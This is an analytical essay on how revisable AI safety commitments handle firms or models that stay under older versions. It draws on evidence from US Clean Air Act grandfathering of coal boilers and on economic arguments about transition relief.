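# Grandfathering and Version Lock-in in Revisable AI Safety Commitments

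## Revisable AI safety commitments and the party that declines a revision

Companies that build the most capable AI models have publicly promised to test them for severe dangers and to act on what they find. Some of these promises are in a document that one company writes for itself, and others are in a text that many companies sign. In both cases, the drafters expect to change the wording as knowledge of the dangers grows. If the new wording is stricter, a company may decline it, and a model that the company released under the old wording may stay in use long afterwards.

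"Grandfathering" and "version lock-in" refer to an old rule continuing to apply after a revision. Drafters can prepare for this by exempting whatever already exists, binding only the parties that accept each new version, binding every party that fails to object, permitting changes in only one direction, or setting an end date for the old version. Lawmakers have tried such rules in other fields. Much of the evidence on exemption comes from US air pollution law, which exempted existing power plants.

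### Safety frameworks and voluntary codes

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which a developer states how it will test its most capable models for severe dangers and respond to the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first such document appeared that September. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new safeguards. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help towards a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI then must not deploy the model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model.

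METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve cover safeguards on deployment, and eleven cover the security of model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model. Nine have capability thresholds, and eight have conditions for halting development. All twelve include a provision on updating the framework. The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and follow one.

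A voluntary code is a set of shared commitments that several developers may sign. A company can rewrite its own framework alone, but changing a code also raises the question of which signatories the change binds.

The main reason to make either kind of document revisable is that developers are still learning what the risks are and how to test for them. Microsoft gives the "nascent and evolving understanding" of risk assessment as a reason for keeping its own thresholds qualitative. The European Union's code also makes some revisions necessary. One of its measures requires a signatory to define risk tiers for each severe danger, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. When a model reaches the top tier, the signatory must therefore add another. Without amendments, a document would soon describe tests for models that no longer mattered.

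### Four common texts, 2024 to 2026

Sixteen companies agreed to the first of the common texts, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more had joined by the end of 2025. The commitments apply to frontier models, which the text, as quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, defines as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model covered in 2024 may therefore no longer be covered in 2026, and new models become covered without any amendment to the text.

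Each Seoul signatory promised to identify the risks of its frontier models, set limits on the risk it would accept, plan safeguards to stay within those limits, and not develop any model that could not be kept within them. Each company writes the details in its own framework, which can change while the common promise stays the same. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also commits signatories to keep checking whether their safeguards are adequate, add others as needed, and take account of emerging best practice and international standards. What the promise requires can therefore change somewhat as practices and standards develop, but it binds companies only weakly, because a company can take account of a new practice and decide against it.

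The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts, followed on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), providers that sign the code can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by adhering to it, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other routes. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern all providers of general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter and must show its compliance with the Act's transparency and copyright duties in some other way.

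The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's new official name for AI in general. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, reported that six executives signed it with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Musk. Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Palantir's chief executive Alex Karp attended the White House event but did not sign.

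Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not break into technical systems. An internal team should check that those controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator should provide an independent assessment of them. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems reported. The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody had announced a means of enforcing it.

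Press accounts of the accord include no fixed term, amendment procedure or way to withdraw. This is only weak evidence that the accord has none, but it would fit a pact whose terms fill a single page, as Basu (2026) described it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Mascellino reported that the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the text leaves open that governments may one day turn its measures into law. The signers plainly expect more to come. Zuckerberg and Amodei each called the accord "a start". If the meetings produce a stricter standard, a company that liked the September text but dislikes the new one could fairly ask whether it ever agreed to take part in that next step.

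The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came six weeks later, on 9 November 2026, from a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. In it, states and companies commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to accountability for everyone involved in AI according to their role, and to sharing information about serious incidents. Developers also commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to maintain ways to shut down models within their control. The complete text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains no clause on revision, duration or withdrawal.

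Signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised. If an authority tightens its standard in 2027, the promise arguably tightens too, without anyone signing anything. The wording leaves unclear whether the signatories meant this or meant only the standards as they stood in November 2026.

Official copies of the Paris Call already differ in their signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil-society bodies as signatories, and describes the statement as open to new endorsements and "being updated". The Dutch government's copy, dated a day later, lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. In the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris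 Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants stress the urgency of results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian copy has the same sentence without verification. This difference matters little because the passage records a consensus and creates no duty. If the word were missing from a commitment, however, a signatory could be genuinely unsure which text it had signed, and the copies have no version numbers to identify it.

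*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk. Adding them later would be a material change, meaning a revision that alters what a commitment requires: its scope, threshold, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. Correcting the list of signers would not be a material change. Without a clause on revision, a current signatory that rejected the new limits could still call itself a signatory of the Paris Call, and others could dispute that, with no agreed rule for settling the disagreement.

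The three recent texts have overlapping but different memberships, so developers hold different sets of promises before anyone revises anything.

| Developer | EU code, 2025 | White House Accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
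| Mistral AI | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| Nvidia | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |

### What can stay old: a model, a signatory or a framework

Talk of a company "staying under the old rules" can refer to three quite different situations.

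Grandfathering can apply to a product. A developer accepts the new version of a code and follows it for everything it builds from then on, but a model it has already released stays under the rules in force at its release. The developer has not declined the revision, and the old rules stop applying once people no longer use that model.

A declining party is a company that signed an earlier version of a common text but does not accept a stricter revision. Its refusal affects more than existing products, because it can build new models for years while promising only what it promised at the beginning. Nothing ends this situation automatically.

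A developer may also revise its own framework. By December 2025, Anthropic's was at version 2.2, OpenAI's at version 2 and Google DeepMind's at version 3.0. Such a revision doesn't need anyone else's agreement, so no party can decline it, and the company can loosen its promises as easily as tighten them. Outsiders who relied on the earlier version can object but cannot block the change. This case overlaps with the other situations when the new framework is stricter and the company must decide whether to apply it to models already in use.

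Grandfathering means exempting existing plants, models or parties from a rule that binds new ones. The word comes from the "grandfather clauses" of several Southern US states around 1900, which exempted men from literacy tests and other voting barriers if they or their ancestors could vote before Black citizens gained that right. Version lock-in means that a party or model stays bound only by an older version of a commitment after a newer one exists.

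Grandfathering and lock-in often occur together, but they arise differently. Grandfathering is an exemption that somebody has to grant, usually the people who write the new rule. Lock-in is a condition that can arise without anyone choosing it. For example, the other signatories may adopt a new text while one company does nothing, which leaves the old text as the last one that company agreed to. A gap in coverage can also exist without lock-in. xAI's gap under the EU code results from what it chose to sign at the outset and did not depend on a newer version appearing.

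### The case of Firm A

In a hypothetical case, Firm A signs version 1 of a voluntary code and releases Model M under it. The other signatories then adopt version 2, which adds requirements for stronger security and for outside testing of each model before release. Firm A declines version 2, perhaps because of cost, fear that outside testers will leak its secrets, or a belief that the new tests are poor. It has broken no promise in version 1 and has not said that it wants to leave the code.

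Which version binds Model M has to be considered separately for each of the two new requirements. One requires testing before release. An outside tester could still examine Model M, but the result would come too late to inform the decision to release it. The other requires security, which still matters because someone could steal Model M tomorrow as easily as a model released next month, however old the promise that covers it. A single rule for all "existing models" will miss this difference.

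An exemption for Firm A's next model is harder to justify. Firm A had not built that model when the others adopted version 2, so the exemption would have to rest on Firm A's signature alone. If that signature entitles the company to version 1 indefinitely, then signing early gives a firm a permanent right to lighter duties, and a newcomer with an identical model would face heavier ones.

If Firm A declines a revision, its public claim to be a signatory of the code would still be literally true but would mislead most readers, who would assume it had signed the current version. The claim can be worth money as well as goodwill. Under the EU code, companies can use adherence to show that they comply with the law, so a regulator would need to know which version a company adheres to before accepting its adherence as evidence of compliance.

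Finally, Firm A's competitors have accepted costs and delays that Firm A avoids. They might keep following version 2 anyway, return to version 1 themselves, or refuse to let Firm A call itself a signatory. They will also have considered this possibility before adopting version 2. A company that expects a rival to stay on version 1, and expects to have no way to respond, has a reason to vote for a weaker version 2 or for no revision.

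## How exempting existing power plants delayed their retirement

Firm A and Model M are hypothetical, and no AI commitment is old enough to show what an exemption does over several decades, but the exemption for US coal power plants is. In the 1970s, Congress imposed expensive pollution controls on new coal boilers and exempted existing ones. Federal agencies have records of individual boilers' size, fuel, running hours, emissions and closure, so economists can compare the exempt boilers with those that had to comply.

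Economists call this vintage-differentiated regulation. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) defines it as standards that depend on when a unit enters service and are stricter for later units. Grandfathering is its extreme form. *Still your grandfather’s boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) lists examples of such regulation from US rules on vehicles, drinking water, drug approval and buildings.

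### What Congress required of new boilers

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which contributes to asthma, bronchitis and acid rain. A power plant's owner can reduce these emissions by buying coal with less sulphur or by installing a scrubber, which removes between 50 and 98% of the gas from a boiler's exhaust.

Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, a boiler larger than 73 megawatts whose construction began after 1971 could release at most 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat from its coal. Owners could meet that limit by installing a scrubber or by burning low-sulphur coal, which was often expensive because the deposits were far away.

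Congress removed most of that choice in 1977. A new boiler of the same size that generated electricity for sale still had to meet the 1.2-pound limit, but its owner also had to cut emissions below what the coal would otherwise have released, by 70% for the cleanest coal and up to 90% for other coal. Because the percentage applied to whatever coal the owner bought, switching to cleaner coal was no longer enough, and new boilers in practice needed scrubbers. Similar rules later covered smaller commercial and industrial boilers, down to 29 megawatts in 1984 and 2.9 megawatts in 1989.

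An owner also needed a permit before building. The National Academies' *Regulatory Overview* describes New Source Review as two permit programmes, one for areas that meet national air-quality standards and one for areas that fail them. In the failing areas, the owner of a new plant generally also had to obtain offsets, which are emission cuts elsewhere that make up for the plant's own pollution. In 2001, sulphur dioxide offsets cost between $6,000 and $7,667 per ton per year. Between 2002 and 2014, a permit for a new coal boiler took 496 days on average.

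Scrubbers were the largest expense. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run. Installing one on a 650-megawatt boiler cost $65 million to $162 million, so scrubbers cost much more per unit of electricity on small boilers. A scrubber also increases the fuel needed per unit of electricity by about 2%.

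A boiler that generated electricity for sale was exempt from the scrubber requirement if its construction had begun before 18 September 1978. It still had to obey state pollution rules and, if construction began after 1971, the 1.2-pound limit. From the 1990s, its owner also needed a tradable permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide it released, and some owners eventually installed scrubbers to save on permits.

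### The modification trigger

Congress set no end date for the exemption, so an exempt boiler kept its status until the owner closed or modified it. A modification trigger is a change to an exempted plant or system that ends its exemption. The Clean Air Act, as quoted by the National Academies, defines a modification as "any physical change, or change in the method of operation" that increases a plant's emissions.

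Repairs made this definition hard to apply. Replacing worn boiler tubes is a physical change, and a boiler that breaks down less often can run for more hours and release more pollution in a year. If every such repair had ended the exemption, few exempt boilers could have stayed in use for long. Regulators therefore did not count routine maintenance as a modification, and owners and regulators then argued over what was routine.

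By the late 1980s, some of Duke Energy's exempt plants had deteriorated so far that they were often or always out of service. An owner would normally have scrapped them, but between 1988 and 2000 Duke replaced or redesigned parts of their boilers, at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit. Bialek and colleagues take this account from documents in a court case against the company.

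EPA had expected cleaner boilers to replace all those without pollution controls within 15 to 25 years, according to the trade journal Power Magazine. When owners kept repairing the old boilers, the agency under President Clinton began to sue, alleging that work such as replacing fans, boiler tubes and feedwater heaters had always counted as modification. The next administration took a different approach in November 2002, when the exemption was 25 years old. EPA completed revisions to New Source Review and proposed a clearer definition of routine maintenance, and both steps were controversial (Congressional Research Service, 2003).

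Some of the lawsuits succeeded. Investigations of 275 boilers between 1999 and 2015 led to settlements, and the boilers lost their exemptions. Under one settlement listed by EPA (2024), Alabama Power had until the end of 2011 to install a scrubber that removed 95% of the sulphur dioxide from one unit of its James H. Miller plant. It also had to give up 7,538 emission permits.

Other cases failed. In a dispute over three old plants, the U.S. District Court (2014) found that the projects at two were routine maintenance, repair and replacement. At the third, the claims for damages under one of the permit programmes came too late. An owner who rebuilt a boiler in the 1990s therefore could not know whether the exemption had ended, and a court might not decide for many years. Anyone who drafts a rule for when an AI system loses its exemption, as the EU has done for changes to a system's design,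 has to make a similar distinction between maintaining a product and creating a new one.

### When an owner keeps an old plant

An owner who wants to produce electricity at the lowest cost will keep an old plant as long as

*c* < *n* + *k*

where *c* is the yearly cost of running the old plant, *n* is the yearly cost of running a new one, and *k* is the yearly share of the cost of building it. The cost of building the old plant does not enter the comparison because the owner has already spent that money. As the old plant ages, repairs become more frequent and *c* rises. Once it passes *n* + *k*, the owner replaces the plant.

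Now suppose that a rule applies only to new plants and adds a yearly compliance cost *s*. The owner keeps the old plant as long as

*c* < *n* + *k* + *s*

The owner keeps the old plant as long as its running cost stays below a certain ceiling. The rule raises that ceiling by exactly the compliance cost, *s*, without making the plant any better. If the plant's running cost rises by a fixed amount *g* each year, the owner keeps it *s*/*g* years longer.

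Suppose a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler costs $80 million to install, which is within EPA's range. Spread evenly over 20 years without interest, that is $4 million a year. Running the scrubber costs another $1.5 million a year, so *s* is $5.5 million. The boiler costs are invented. A new boiler costs $30 million a year in total without a scrubber, and the old one costs $27 million a year to run, rising by $1 million each year.

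| Who needs a scrubber | Old boiler's yearly cost after *t* years | Yearly cost of a new boiler | Owner replaces the old boiler after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $27 million + $1 million × *t* | $30 million | 3 years |
| New boilers only | $27 million + $1 million × *t* | $35.5 million | 8.5 years |
| Old and new boilers | $32.5 million + $1 million × *t* | $35.5 million | 3 years |

The rule delays retirement because it treats the two boilers differently, not because it is strict. If both need a scrubber, the compliance cost appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. In practice, the owner might then close the old boiler even before the third year, because its scrubber would have fewer years to pay for itself.

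The magazine Regulation (2006) described an exemption as a valuable asset that belongs to the old plant, so the owner can keep it only by keeping the plant. In the example, the exemption is worth up to $5.5 million a year, and the owner loses all of it by building a cleaner replacement.

An exempt boiler may also run more while it stays open, because utilities and grid operators use the plants with the lowest running costs first. A scrubber uses fuel and needs maintenance, so a boiler without one costs less to run. Bushnell and Wolfram point out in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* that if old plants stay open longer or run more, a rule for new plants may increase total pollution for a time.

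Firm A faces a similar choice between continuing to sell Model M and replacing it with a model that must meet version 2's security and outside testing requirements, which make replacement more expensive. But Firm A has a reason to replace Model M that a boiler's owner didn't have, because a new AI model can usually do things its predecessor can't, while a new boiler produces the same electricity as the old one. The cost of compliance may be small compared with the value of those new capabilities.

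### How much longer exempt boilers ran

Bialek, Gregory, Revesz and Pals compared exempt boilers with otherwise similar boilers subject to New Source Review. Their data covered 1,238 coal boilers at 429 power plants from 1985 to 2017, during which 542 boilers retired. Federal records of which boilers were exempt were incomplete and inconsistent, so they inferred each boiler's status from its age, size and use. For large boilers that began operating between 1981 and 1988, they looked up when construction had begun, and in some cases asked the power plant.

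They also collected individual states' sulphur rules back to 1970, since an exempt boiler in a strict state might need a scrubber anyway. They left out California, Maine, Ohio and Pennsylvania because those states' rules were too complicated to match to individual boilers.

Their regressions estimate how a boiler's exemption relates to its running hours, its chance of staying in service another year and its emissions per hour of operation. They adjust for age, size, other pollution rules, permit prices, fuel prices and growth in demand, and for lasting differences between states and between utilities. A boiler counts as exempt if it was exempt at the start, even if it later lost that status. Otherwise, the exempt group would increasingly consist of boilers whose owners had decided against upgrading them.

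The team published a revised version in a journal as *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), and every headline number changed.

| Effect of the exemption | Working paper, 2022 | Journal article, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a boiler retires in a given year | 1.5 percentage points lower (84% of the average rate) | 2.4 percentage points lower (a 60% reduction) |
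| Extra running time per year | About 787 hours | About 1,150 hours |
| Damage from extra sulphur dioxide | Up to $65 billion, in 1998 | Up to $2.5 billion a year |

An effect of one or two percentage points adds up because it applies every year. As an illustration, imagine 100 boilers with a constant chance of retiring each year. If a drop of 1.5 points equals 84% of the average retirement rate, that average is about 1.8%. If that were the rate without an exemption, 70 boilers would still be running after 20 years, compared with 94 if they were exempt. The journal article's numbers imply a rate of about 4% without the exemption and 1.6% with it, which would leave 44 and 72 boilers running after 20 years. Real retirement rates rise with age, so these are not forecasts, but under both versions' numbers the exemption leaves at least 24 more boilers open out of every 100.

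The estimate of harm is much less certain than the estimates of what owners did. The 2022 paper calculates it by adding up three sources of extra pollution: exempt boilers ran for more hours, more of them stayed open, and they released more sulphur dioxide per hour, about 2.05 pounds more for each megawatt of capacity. It assumes that without the exemption, the country would have generated just as much electricity from coal, with cleaner boilers making up the difference. On that assumption, the roughly 500 exempt boilers in the calculation would have released about 1.5 million tons less in 1998, a cut of about a third. By 2017 the difference had fallen to about 0.5 million tons because other rules had tightened.

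Damages of $65 billion from 1.5 million tons come to about $43,000 per ton. The earlier version of the paper valued every ton at the estimated harm from one additional ton in 2011, and warned that this tends to overstate the total. In the journal version, the damages fell by more than 95% even though the effects on retirement and running hours grew, so the drop must come from something else, such as the value per ton, the emission rates or the years covered. The $65 billion figure should no longer be used, but the journal version still finds that exempt boilers stayed open longer and ran more.

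The 2022 paper also shows that the exemption mattered less in states with stricter sulphur rules. These rules had almost no effect on boilers that already had to comply with New Source Review, but they reduced the advantage of exempt ones. The paper estimates that tightening a state's limit from 1.2 to 0.6 pounds per million British thermal units cuts exempt boilers' extra running time by about 320 hours a year and their extra chance of survival by half a percentage point. In the inequality, a tighter state limit raises *c*, the cost of the old boiler, and so narrows the gap that Congress created.

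The advantage was also smaller in counties that failed the national air-quality standards. For the smallest boilers, the exemption added an estimated 2,500 hours a year in areas that met the standards and had no other sulphur rules, but only about 630 hours in areas that failed them. The advantage in survival disappeared in the areas that failed. The paper suggests that local officials, the press or the owners themselves may have put more effort into reducing pollution there. An exemption from one rule does less damage if another authority still regulates the exempt plants.

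Evidence from other countries supports the US result. In *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival*, Coysh, Johnstone and colleagues (2019) studied coal-fired units in 31 countries between 1962 and 2012, comparing places by how much their air-pollution limits differed between old and new plants. According to Bialek and colleagues' summary, plants retired at a significantly older age where the difference was greater. The US result is therefore less likely to be due only to some peculiarity of US electricity markets.

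### Thirty years, as legislators expected

When Congress debated the 1977 exemption, legislators expected the exempt plants to retire without further intervention, because they thought a coal plant's economic life was ordinarily about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee told a hearing that most of the 200 coal plants then more than 20 years old would be "phased out of operation in the next 5 to 20 years".

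More than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018, when they were at least 41 years old. In *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke blame the exemption for this and for grave harm to public health. Revesz also co-wrote the boiler study, so the two works are not independent.

The boilers' long lives do not by themselves prove that the exemption kept them running. Legislators may have underestimated how long boilers would last under any rule. Congress would hardly have needed an end date if exempt plants had closed within 30 years, as it assumed. Because it relied on that assumption instead of writing a date into the Act, the exemption continued for plants that stayed open longer.

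### Other reasons why old plants stay open

In the 2022 data, exempt boilers on average ran less than the others and were more likely to have retired, which is the opposite of the study's result. They were also older and smaller, and their longer life appears only after adjusting for such differences. The reliability of the finding therefore depends on how well those adjustments were made.

Age is the hardest difference to control for, because a boiler's construction date determined both its age and whether it was exempt. For example, no boiler built in 1965 had to comply from the start, whereas every large utility boiler built in 1995 did. It would be best to compare boilers built just before and just after the cut-off, but too few of those had retired for a reliable estimate. The authors argue that newer boilers were more efficient and should have lasted longer, so any remaining bias makes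 the exemption's effect look too small. That is reasonable for efficiency, but it does not rule out other differences missing from the data, such as older plants being on better sites.

Scrubbers also use corrosive chemicals that can shorten a boiler's life. Some boilers under New Source Review may therefore have closed because they wore out sooner, in which case part of the estimated effect didn't come from owners protecting an exemption. But comparing the two groups would also miss any delay that they share. The owner of a boiler that already has a scrubber would need to buy another for its replacement, so the higher price of new boilers discourages closure in both groups.

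The way US states set electricity prices gives some owners another reason to keep old plants. Davis and Weber (2025), in *Does Regulation Distort Exit Decisions?*, studied coal and gas units between 2010 and 2023. In many states, a regulator sets prices so that a utility recovers its costs and earns a fixed return on its investment. A utility with a new $1 billion plant and an allowed return of 10% earns $100 million on it in the first year. If the utility closes the plant before writing off the investment, it loses the return on the remainder. A company that sells electricity at market prices has no such guarantee and closes a plant when it stops making money.

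Davis and Weber found that units under price regulation or public ownership were 45% less likely to close than other units, which amounts to an average of 8.4 more years of operation. This difference could distort the comparison of exempt and non-exempt boilers, because investor-owned utilities ran a larger share of the exempt ones. Bialek and colleagues partly address this by repeating their analysis for investor-owned utilities alone, and they still find an effect on survival. For running hours, they also have to assume that opening electricity markets to competition affected exempt and non-exempt boilers equally.

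Market conditions also mattered a great deal. Davis and Weber cite a study by Linn and McCormack, which found that cheap natural gas and weak demand explained 80% of coal plant retirements in the eastern US grid between 2005 and 2015. Consistent with this, the boiler study found that the exemption added about 1,000 running hours a year before 2010 but had no statistically significant effect afterwards. Once gas became cheap enough, owners no longer compared an old coal boiler with a new one that needed a scrubber, so the exemption lost much of its value.

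Not every industry has shown the same pattern. In a study that Bialek and colleagues review, Levinson found no significant relation between New Source Review exemptions and the age of facilities in commercial printing and paint manufacturing. This is consistent with the inequality. If compliance costs little compared with the other costs of a new facility, an exemption hardly changes when an owner replaces the old one.

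### How owners respond to enforcement and expected rules

One possible remedy for exemptions that last too long is a stricter modification trigger. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) examined what happened when EPA enforced the existing trigger more strictly. Bushnell and Wolfram found that owners cut capital spending at the exempt plants most at risk of losing their status, but found no discernible effect on emissions or on the plants' use of other inputs.

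Owners did not respond to the threat by cleaning up their plants, at least not enough to show in the data. Pollution might have risen if owners were putting off repairs and letting efficiency fall, but the plants did not become measurably dirtier either. Other work that Bialek and colleagues cite found that plants reduced emissions when EPA seemed likely to take action against them, so the evidence on pollution is mixed. The evidence on investment is clearer, and it shows a weakness in any trigger based on physical changes, which is that an owner can keep an exemption by putting off work on a plant, even if that work would have been useful.

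Owners can also respond before a rule exists. Clay, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994*, collected data on virtually every US fossil-fuel power plant over those years. They found that coal plants became 16% less productive, meaning they generated less electricity from the same inputs, after the government declared that their county failed the air-quality standards, which put existing plants under pressure to cut pollution. Only plants built before 1963 suffered this loss.

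An earlier Clean Air Act, passed in 1963, led to almost no enforcement, but it gave the federal government authority to control air pollution for the first time, and utilities seem to have understood that more regulation would follow. They began to design plants with taller chimneys and equipment to catch soot, and a 1970 government report predicted that many new coal units would leave room for sulphur controls still in development. Plants designed with future rules in mind did better once those rules took effect.

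This finding strengthens the case against exemptions in one respect. A company that expects an exemption has less reason to spend money preparing for a rule than one that expects the rule to cover everything it owns. But Clay and colleagues also show that regulators could act on old plants without New Source Review. Although the exemption slowed the replacement of old plants, other parts of the same Act encouraged it. Generation moved from old plants to newer, more productive ones, and nationally this shift offset about half of the productivity lost at individual plants.

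Expecting a rule can also lead owners to pollute more before it takes effect. McKinley (2025), in *Short Circuited*, studied the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 rule that would have required deep cuts in carbon dioxide from existing power plants by 2030. After the Supreme Court unexpectedly suspended the rule in February 2016, coal plants reduced their carbon dioxide emissions by 7.7% relative to gas plants. McKinley argues that owners had been running coal plants harder because they expected to close them soon and had no reason to limit wear. On this explanation, the suspension gave them a reason to make the plants last again. The extra use had an estimated social cost of more than $22 billion a year.

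A model does not wear out, so Firm A would gain nothing in this way by running Model M harder before an exemption ended. But it could try to release a model before an exemption's cut-off date. Utilities had little chance to do this, because Congress passed the amendments in August 1977, the cut-off for large utility boilers came in September 1978, and a coal boiler takes years to plan and approve. Bialek and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that owners brought construction forward to qualify, although they lacked the data to check. A developer with a nearly finished model could much more easily release it a few weeks early.

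## Arguments for exempting existing parties, and their limits

The exemption kept many old coal boilers running for longer, but that alone does not show that Congress should have required a scrubber on every one of them in 1977. A scrubber on a boiler two years from closure would have cost tens of millions of dollars and prevented little pollution. Lawyers and economists use the term "transition relief" for anything that softens a new rule for people who invested under the old one, including exemptions, delays and compensation. They disagree about when it does more good than harm.

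### When refitting costs more than the harm it prevents

Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, makes an economic case for some exemptions. Suppose a firm owns a safety device that leaves a 7% chance of a $700,000 accident, an expected loss of $49,000. A better device would lower the chance to 5% and the expected loss to $35,000, but it costs $20,000. The firm should keep the old device, because replacing it would cost $20,000 to avoid $14,000 of expected harm. A newcomer has no device, so the better one would reduce its risk by much more than two percentage points. A rule requiring the better device can therefore be right for newcomers but wasteful for the existing firm.

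In Shavell's full version, an exemption is worthwhile if

*x* + *r* − *m* − *v* > *b*

where *x* is the price of the new device, *r* is the cost of refitting (such as halting production), *m* is the upkeep of the old device, *v* is its resale value, and *b* is the expected harm that the switch would avoid. Small changes in these amounts can reverse the answer. In the last three rows of the table, the accident would cost $900,000, and the best new device costs $22,000 and lowers the risk to 4%.

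| Situation | Net cost of switching | Harm avoided | Exempt the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700,000 accident | $20,000 | $14,000 | Yes |
| Same, but the old device needs $9,000 of upkeep | $11,000 | $14,000 | No |
| Same, but the old device resells for $10,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 | No |
| $900,000 accident | $22,000 | $27,000 | No |
| Same, with $8,000 of refitting | $30,000 | $27,000 | Yes |
| Same, but refitting costs only $1,000 during a renovation | $23,000 | $27,000 | No |

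The formula does not include what the firm originally paid for the old device. Past spending matters only if it bought something that still reduces risk. Precautions that a firm has to repeat, such as inspecting a tank for leaks, do not qualify. Inspections cost the same this year whatever the firm did last year, so Shavell would apply a stricter inspection rule to everyone immediately. Staff training can count as a lasting investment, because trained employees keep using what they learned.

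Whether an exemption is justified can change over time. If a new zoning rule requires houses to stand 50 feet from the road, moving a house that stands 30 feet away would cost tens of thousands of dollars, for a mostly aesthetic benefit. Neither the cost nor the benefit changes much over the decades, so Shavell accepts a permanent exemption for the house. An old power plant, by contrast, becomes more expensive to maintain while pollution controls improve, so Shavell would put a time limit on its exemption or require the owner to keep justifying it.

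### How firms plan when they expect relief

A more familiar argument for exemption is that people relied on the old rule. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, objects that this argument is circular because people can reasonably expect relief only if governments usually grant it, so their expectations cannot determine whether governments should. Shavell also rejects one version of the argument, that firms will avoid an activity if its safety standards might rise. His reason is that too many firms already take part, since those that meet a standard usually don't pay for the harm they still cause.

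Kaplow's main objection is that the prospect of relief encourages firms to overinvest before the rule changes. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow 1986) compares the risk of a new law with other business risks. If a government pays for flood damage, people build too much on flood plains. Similarly, a manufacturer that expects relief if regulators ban its potentially dangerous product will invest too much in it. Without relief, the manufacturer would be usefully cautious, investing less the more likely the danger seemed.

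Shavell replies that the expectation of an exemption affects firms' choice of precautions less where regulators prescribe them. A firm that must install a particular scrubber can't choose a worse one because it expects an exemption later. But regulators never prescribe everything. For example, utilities that left room for future sulphur controls kept down their refitting costs. An owner has less reason to leave that room if it expects high refitting costs to earn it an exemption.

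Kaplow and Shavell also disagree about insurance. Kaplow expects private insurers to cover the risk of legal change more efficiently than government relief does, and notes that shareholders in large companies can spread the risk across many investments. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, answers that such insurance is largely unavailable because a new law causes losses for many policyholders at once. Shavell's argument supports making the new standard somewhat milder, but it does not require a different standard for existing firms.

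If a government grants relief, Kaplow generally prefers compensation to exemption where a product is dangerous, because the government can then stop production at once. An exemption lets existing producers continue, and a general delay also lets new ones start. But Kaplow's argument against relief assumes that the new rule is good. Firm A might answer that version 2's tests are poor. If Firm A were right, exempting it would do little damage, but correcting the tests for everyone would be better.

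### Buying votes and signatures

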